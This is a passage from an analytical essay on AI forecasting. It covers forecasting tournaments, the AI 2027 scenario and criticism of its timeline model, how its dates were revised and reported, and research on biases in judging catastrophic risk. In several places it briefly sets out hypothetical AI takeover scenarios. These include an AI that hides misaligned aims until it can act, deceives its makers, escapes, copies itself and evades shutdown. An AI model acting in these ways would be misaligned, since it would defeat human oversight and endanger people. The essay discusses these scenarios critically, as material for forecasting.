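Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the results were far from independent, and it is safer to count them as one large surprise. Each result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all of them and the experts' figures about 1 in 500, which would have favoured the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

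The same superforecasters were too optimistic about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. So the errors on AI did not come from general pessimism about technology. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

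Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants, on average, did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

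The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose views on extinction to trust. They sorted participants into four bands by accuracy and compared the bands' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for every kind of risk, so there is no evidence so far that better forecasters are either more or less worried. But with 38 questions, only some of them about AI, the comparison could have missed a modest link.

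Other groups of skilled forecasters disagree as well. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared the tournament's forecasts with those of Samotsvety, a small forecasting team. Samotsvety's members gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. A takeover might not kill that many people, but the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

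The tournament led Alexander to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent, though he admitted that he could not bring himself to go as low as either group. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the organisers asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. By then, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, while the median superforecaster had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. Forecasters who underestimated the cost should trust their sense of the pace of AI somewhat less, but whether they should also raise their estimate of extinction depends on why it was low.

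### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The tournament's participants were generally not very frightened of AI, but respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest were. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 respondents' predictions for 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If belief in a catastrophe narrative inflates people's expectations, it should have inflated this group's predictions.

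The forecasters' median predictions were mostly close on five tests of AI ability. They expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7 percent. They expected 88 percent on a test of software repairs, which was about seven points too high. On a test of cybersecurity skills, they expected 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. They were furthest off about money, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

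The survey also asked respondents to estimate the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how much its models could help with various kinds of harm. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These worried forecasters had doubted that models would give useful help to novices who wanted to make such weapons, and by OpenAI's standard they were wrong. But the ratings only measure what a model could help someone do, so the respondents might have predicted them well and still have exaggerated the number of attacks.

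The respondents did overestimate other people's concern. The median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament had also overestimated their fellow forecasters' concern, which suggests that people who think about AI risk a lot overestimate how much others think about it.

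The review is limited because its respondents volunteered through social media and a newsletter, and because the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, helped write the analysis. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so the good results did not depend on one group.

By October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) had scored about eighteen months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to eighteen months.

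Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of such a success by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's charge of hype was wrong, though one success doesn't make Schmidt a good forecaster.

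In early 2025, Todd wrote that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and readers accused Todd of repeating what AI executives said. Todd's figures turned out to be mostly too low. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasts assumed it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. Todd had also misjudged how test scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both double the score, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12.

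Some predictions were too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims it can find. By August 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five is a small sample, but it shows how someone who follows only famous predictions could conclude that AI always disappoints. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later nearer 75 percent.

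Todd's method probably overstates how common underestimates were. If AI had already passed a forecast for the end of 2026 in April, that forecast counts as too low. But a forecast that AI had not reached in October doesn't yet count as too high, because it could still come true by December. One example is Todd's own prediction that the leading companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare. Even so, the gaps in mathematics are too large for either problem to explain.

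### From capabilities to catastrophe or salvation

People who were right about the speed of AI progress are not necessarily right about where it leads. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgments: how likely very powerful AI is, and how likely it is to destroy humanity if it comes. Test scores are evidence mainly about the first.

In Karger's follow-up, the sceptics put the risk of disaster at 0.1 percent and the worried camp put it at 25 percent. If all of that risk came from powerful AI, the sceptics' estimate is a 90 percent chance of powerful AI multiplied by about a 0.11 percent chance of disaster if it arrives. The worried camp's estimate is an 88 percent chance of powerful AI multiplied by a 28 percent chance of disaster if it arrives. If both camps became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimates would rise to 0.11 percent and 28 percent, slightly further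 apart than before.

The speed of progress still matters to people who are calm because they expect powerful AI to arrive late. A sceptic who expected it in the 2090s, after a century of safety work, should worry more if it looks likely in the 2030s. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance of advanced AI by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070, up from 0.38 percent without that condition. The higher figure is still only about a third of the AI experts' estimate.

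As Alexander pointed out, humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 3 percent or 0.4 percent was the better estimate. It would favour the lower figure by only about 1.03 to 1. The wording of such questions can also change the answers, which makes small differences between tiny probabilities even harder to interpret.

Hopeful forecasts need the same separation. Powerful AI might arrive on schedule and still take decades to cure most diseases, because new drugs have to pass trials and reach patients. So far the wider effects have been smaller than the test scores might suggest. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI cautions that its tests use tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike most real research. Revenue, the main exception, grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, but that doesn't show that people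 are living longer.

Events closer to the outcomes that people hope for or fear would provide better evidence. The sceptics in the follow-up gave only about a 1 percent chance that independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. Believers in salvation could make a similar commitment by naming a disease, a date and how much they expect AI to have reduced deaths from that disease by then.

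## How AI 2027 and other dated predictions were made, revised and received

*AI 2027* dated its predictions, and its team later moved the dates both earlier and later as evidence came in and published lists of its mistakes. By the four marks of prophecy, the team mostly treated its claims as forecasts, although some newspapers turned them into a fixed date for the end of humanity. By contrast, Kurzweil has kept the same dates for decades, Musk keeps postponing his, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict an outcome without giving a date.

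### What the scenario predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in a RAND forecasting programme, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they are automating much of the company's coding, and during 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

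The mechanism is Good's intelligence explosion, broken into stages that each speed up the research leading to the next. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes Kokotajlo listing four milestones on the way to superintelligence. The first was a superhuman coder, which he expected in early 2027 if current trends held.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" in which AI kills nearly everyone and a more hopeful "slowdown". In the race ending, robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies "for future study or revival". This faintly resembles the resurrection that Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil, though few readers would find it comforting.

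The team said their goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

*AI 2027* called its own task "impossible", like predicting the course of a third world war that started in 2027. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that any single detail was unlikely to be right. For example, the team gave about a 10 or 20 percent chance to the goal that the AI in the story ends up with.

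The year in the title was roughly the team's mode, the year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, then 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is only 20 percent. The team explained the difference in a footnote at launch and added a plainer note near the top of the page in November 2025.

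Events in a story built from the most likely next steps also tend to happen too early. If a project has three stages, each of which will most likely take six months but could take two years, the project in the story finishes after eighteen months. The real project will usually take longer, because at least one stage will probably overrun.

### How the timeline model worked

The team also published a computer model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. They defined it as an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The fullest explanation of the model is in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym.

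The simpler of its two versions relies on time horizons, a measure from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about twice as fast towards the end of that period. The model then worked as follows:

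1. It started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.
2. Each forecaster chose the horizon that would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.
3. Each gave roughly a 40 percent chance to steady doubling and roughly a 40 percent chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.
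4. They added a few months for the new coder to become cheap and fast.
5. They shortened the total wait to allow for AI helping with AI research along the way.
6. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, which produced a range of dates.

Finally, they adjusted the result by judgment to allow for things the model left out, such as geopolitics.

The team preferred the second version. It began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added time for the gaps between passing a test and doing the real job. It used the same growth curves in between. The team's write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code didn't use this curve and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen. Lifland said the curve had "informed" their choices and agreed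 to make this clear. titotal had at first accused the team of leaving those dates out of their write-up, but withdrew the accusation after finding them in a table.

### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main objection concerns the superexponential curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total for all future doublings is 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which equals 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, after which the formula gives meaningless answers. The starting horizon doesn't appear anywhere in that sum.

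The table shows how long an AI would take to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon from three starting points. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out the model's other steps.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

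Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter, at 15 nanoseconds, delays the AI by more than thirteen years under steady doubling, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. When a Reddit user tried this start in the team's code, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

The date depends heavily on how fast the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the one before, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months. If each took 15 percent less, it would do so after 30. The original model set the reduction at 10 percent and allowed for no uncertainty about it. The caption of a graph that the team published with the scenario gave 15 percent, and Lifland confirmed that the graph was only a rough illustration and that the model had not produced it.

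titotal did not claim that AI progress cannot accelerate, only that there was very little evidence for this particular curve. METR had just eleven data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

The team had offered some reasons for the superexponential curve. They thought that moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks took less extra skill than moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of very long tasks. The team also pointed to the recent speed-up in METR's data, though METR had said the speed-up might be temporary. They mentioned the idea that a superhuman AI should have no limit on task length, but would not endorse it.

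The model may also have exaggerated how much AI was already helping researchers. When titotal ran its speed-up formula backwards, the result implied that AI progress was about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent.

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication, accepted some of its criticisms and revised the model to allow for uncertainty about the rate of shrinkage. The team also had a partial answer to the objection about infinity, since the model stopped using the curve once the horizon reached the chosen threshold. They argued that publishing a flawed model was justified because it was the least bad one available and let others see where their dates came from. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a defense from outside the team, welcomed the substance of titotal's article but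 argued that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. These replies justify publishing the model but don't supply the missing evidence for the curve.

The team later conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a way to predict automated coding. Nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would, and disagreements about the shape of the curve lead to very different dates.

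They now gave most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2. He thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months and that full automation of coding corresponded to an uplift of about 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated around May 2028, counting from August 2026. If uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, the same calculation would give spring 2030. The method's weak point is its data, which come partly from Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity.

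### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI going back to 2018, although it reconstructs some of the early ones from rough statements. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two rows come from the team's later updates.

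| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (launch of *AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Team's range: 35–65% chance before 2028 | Team's range: 35–65% chance before 2028 |

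AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, because METR's newer data showed faster progress and because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 so impressed Kokotajlo that he lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one.

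A critic could still be suspicious that AGI stayed roughly three to five years away in Kokotajlo's forecasts for three years. His median in the table was 2027 at the end of 2022 and December 2030 at the start of 2026. Prophets' dates often recede in the same way. But the team replaced the method behind the missed date, as an honest forecaster should, and then moved the dates earlier when the evidence changed. Lifland's dates moved even further, from 2060 to 2031 in under four years. He had at first discounted early dates because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards them.

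The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They count it as having arrived once a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, giving it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

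Their main new evidence was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The team concluded that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

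The team admitted that the model had been wrong and listed possible causes, but kept using it. They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and half of those had a superhuman researcher by February 2027. These were the least expected outcomes of a model that had just failed, so the February 2027 date deserves little weight. Simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, are more credible, although some rely on Anthropic's own accounts of how much AI is helping.

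Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also argued that many people were only then absorbing evidence that had been available for months.

Since August 2026, the team's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, an uneventful 2027 will not count against the team. This condition is legitimate because the team announced it in advance. But the team is also calling for a pause, and the team and its critics could later disagree about whether one took place. If companies continue at full speed, the forecasts can still be clearly tested.

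### The team's record

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who in February 2026 had put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, also listed specific predictions that were wrong. They had expected AI to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but progress on it was surprisingly slow. By August 2026 the team's estimate of the pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. They judged that the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but that the chapter on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, had not. The companies' security was also worse than the scenario had assumed, and the team's largest numerical error was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI.

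The improvement between February and August should be read with some caution, because the team dropped several older predictions from the second review, including those about mid-2025 test scores, which removed the slow SWE-bench result. But the team did not always grade itself generously. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that events were only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, though it noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

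The speed-up of AI research matters most to the plot, and the team's estimates of it have changed a lot. Early in 2026 they put it at 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted for that point, and by November they thought it was ahead of schedule. Some of that change reflects real progress, but some probably comes from the difficulty of measuring how much faster researchers work with AI.

Kokotajlo's reputation comes partly from an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that models would reason through problems in written steps, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that a single training run would cost $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who missed the publication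 date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write AI 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the 2021 essay "got many things wrong". For example, AI propaganda has been less effective than it predicted.

The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo can foresee several years of AI development, but much weaker evidence that he can predict an intelligence explosion. In the launch post for AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he recalled that he had meant to continue the earlier story to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the one scenario from 2021 that held up well and forget the others. A reader who accepts the later dates only because of the earlier success is relying on the forecaster's standing, the fourth mark of prophecy. Readers can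 avoid this by using the published model and grades.

### A forecast of slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known rival forecast, the essay "AI as Normal Technology", in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy greatly, but over decades, because organisations need time to adopt a new tool, change how they work and satisfy safety rules. They also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give an AI power over people.

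Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast allows for fast AI research. In their view, a laboratory could make a brilliant discovery today and hospitals could still take many years to use it, so rapid progress on tests is only weak evidence against them. That follows from their argument, but it also protects the forecast, because a prediction of "decades" can't be called wrong for a long time. A strict reader would ask both them and the *AI 2027* team which events within a few years would change their minds. For Narayanan and Kapoor, an obvious candidate would be the automation of most office work by 2030.

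The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest, and in November 2025 the AI Futures Project published an article on their common ground. Both accept that AI able to match top experts at nearly everything would not be a normal technology. They disagree mainly about how soon, if ever, such AI will exist. The November 2026 forecasts make that disagreement much easier to test.

### Fixed dates, moving dates and no date

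Kurzweil has barely changed his dates. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in 2005 he put the singularity at 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The first prediction can be tested, and Kurzweil has bet on it. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $10,000 each on whether, by 2029, a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person.

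Kurzweil's keeping the same date for 25 years could reflect a refusal to revise, which is the second mark of prophecy, or a forecast that was right from the start and needed no revision. In 1999 many experts thought 2029 absurdly early, and by late 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AGI at around the same time or sooner. A single unchanging year does not show whether his confidence rose and fell with the evidence, which a reader needs to know to tell a good forecast from stubbornness. His date for the singularity is harder to check because it refers to a vast expansion of human intelligence, which has no agreed measure.

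Musk's predictions are usually specific enough to be proved wrong, and many have been. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that to the end of 2026 or to 2027. He has kept making confident short-range predictions after earlier ones failed. Someone who predicts every year that an event will happen the next year will eventually be right if it ever happens, but should get little credit for it.

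Companies make dated predictions too. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this in checkable terms and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. The article credited the company for making a prediction, but criticized the prediction as imprecise and lacking earlier milestones. *AI 2027* includes such milestones, so readers could start grading it within months.

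Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but they give no date or series of milestones, so it should not count in their favour that they haven't missed a date. They could make part of the claim testable by predicting how weaker systems will behave, for instance how often models trained with present methods will resist correction, and by saying what result would make them less confident.

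### What readers made of the dates

Audiences can treat even a careful forecast as a prophecy, and the clearest evidence is in press coverage. After the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, the Daily Mirror ran the headline "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The business magazine Inc reported that an expert had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. The team objected that they had never been confident about any particular year.

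The AI 2027 team also complained that journalists had made the revision look larger than it was by comparing the old mode, 2027, with the new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but the change looked like three and a half years when measured from 2027. Several reports also presented Lifland's settings on the team's website as Kokotajlo's view.

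The team is partly to blame. They put a single year in the title and explained the difference between mode and median only in a footnote. They admitted they had not displayed their old medians prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

Less is known about ordinary readers. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a video about the scenario drew millions of views, but these figures don't measure how many people believed it. titotal attributed the scenario's success to its mix of a gripping story and rigorous-looking research, and objected to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". titotal reported seeing this happen with *AI 2027* but did not count the cases.

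According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario, though the evidence for this is thin. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Neither shows that an official accepted the scenario's dates, since politicians also read and question people they disagree with.

By November 2026, Mowshowitz worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility. This time they could have got that impression from the team's own headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Below it, the team estimated only a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Nobody has surveyed readers on whether they remembered the headline or the probabilities.

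## Experiments on how people judge catastrophic risks

Experiments have found some biases that make people overestimate catastrophic risks and others that make people underestimate them. They don't establish which kind is stronger when people think about AI, because most used questions about other things, such as floods and diplomatic crises. Research on question wording did test estimates of AI risk directly, and in one case a new format cut the public's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by a factor of about 600,000.

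People who worry about AI have long known about these biases. Yudkowsky described many of them in "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", a chapter of the 2008 volume that also contains Hughes's essay on millennialism. He wanted people to take extinction more seriously, and much of the chapter explains why they might not. But it also covers overconfidence and the tendency to believe detailed stories, both of which are reasons to doubt many predictions of doom. He also warned that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to fit some known bias. A critic should therefore find the mistake in an argument before explaining it psychologically.

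### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The great majority thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability made the same mistake. When the researchers left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

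Forecasters made a similar error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and their average was 0.47 percent. Students gave a 2.2 percent chance to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1 percent to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

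The longer version seems to convince people because it includes a plausible cause. In one problem, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the problem paired one man's age with another man's heart attack, only 29 percent made the corresponding mistake. In another problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. Only 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50 percent among students whose list said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police.

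People made the error even when money was at stake. Students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up when the researchers rolled a die. About 65 percent of those playing for money chose a six-roll sequence over a five-roll sequence contained within it, so their choice could never win unless the shorter one won too. People did better when the logic was easier to see. When other students read arguments for both sequences, 76 percent picked the correct argument. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make the error much less often when asked how many people fit each description instead of how probable it is.

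Another possible explanation for the forecasters' result is that those who considered only the break in relations hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland. Learning how something could happen is a good reason to think it more likely. The experiment can't show whether the detail made the 0.47 percent estimate too high or a lack of imagination made the 0.14 percent estimate too low. A sceptic who becomes more worried after reading *AI 2027* might likewise have been misled by a good story or have learned of a danger they had overlooked. One test would be to ask that reader how likely the whole story is and how likely its ending is by any route. Rating the whole story as more likely than its ending would be a clear mistake, but raising both estimates might not be.

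A catastrophe story becomes less likely with each uncertain step. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33 percent.

| The story so far | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI research keeps up its present pace | 80% |
| A company then builds a superintelligence | 64% |
| Its aims differ from its makers' aims | 51% |
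| It hides this until it can act | 41% |
| People fail to stop it | 33% |

Each step helps explain the next, so a reader may feel more confident at the bottom of the table than at the top. The same arithmetic applies to a salvation story. Suppose AI has to identify the cause of a disease, design a drug, get it through trials, win approval for it and get it to most patients. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is again 33 percent. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post about the Istanbul experiment, Yudkowsky asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

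None of these experiments used a story about AI, but they give a reason to expect that *AI 2027*, with its named company and month-by-month plot, persuades some readers more than a bare list of its claims would. Nobody has measured the size of that effect by giving the story to some readers and the list to others.

### Memorable examples and small numbers

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Students asked for words ending in "-ing" listed 6.4 on average, and those asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter listed 2.9, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many words of each kind they would find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4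 for the "-ing" words and 4.7 for the larger group that includes them.

Films about killer robots give people many memorable examples of machines turning on humans, so availability could raise estimates of AI risk. It could also lower them, because nobody can remember a case of human extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an argument that people neglect new kinds of risk for this reason. A critic who attributes fear of AI to availability should therefore show that films influenced people's estimates, for instance by comparing people who have seen many such films with people who have not.

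Risk estimates can also be too high for reasons that have little to do with stories. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate rare events, underestimate very likely ones and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. One reason is that errors near the end of a scale can be large in only one direction. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1 percent. If nine people say 0.1 percent and one careless person says 10 percent, the average is about 1.1 percent, eleven times too high. No careless answer could lower the average by as much, because the lowest possible answer is zero. The median would still be 0.1 percent, which is one reason to prefer medians for rare events.

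This tendency could raise a sceptic's estimate of extinction, but it would lower the estimate of someone with good reason to be 99 percent sure of it. It also affects hopeful forecasts. A person who thinks AI has almost no chance of ending death by 2035 may still write 5 percent, because zero feels too definite.

### When splitting a risk makes it look too small

Breaking a story into steps protects against the conjunction fallacy, but it can also make the estimate too low. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known report that estimates AI risk this way. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he estimated the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by multiplying several factors, including how likely AI systems are to be agentic (to act in the world in pursuit of goals) and how likely a "warning shot" is (a smaller disaster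 that alerts people in time). His final estimate was above 10 percent. Reviewers used the same model but reached different figures because they disagreed about the factors.

When people estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, small errors repeated at each step can change the result a lot. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 90 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The true risk is then 53 percent. A cautious forecaster who dislikes sounding certain and writes 80 percent for each step gets 26 percent, and one who writes 70 percent gets 12 percent, though each step's estimate looks reasonable by itself. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one. For example, an AI that has already deceived its makers and escaped might be much harder to stop than AI in general.

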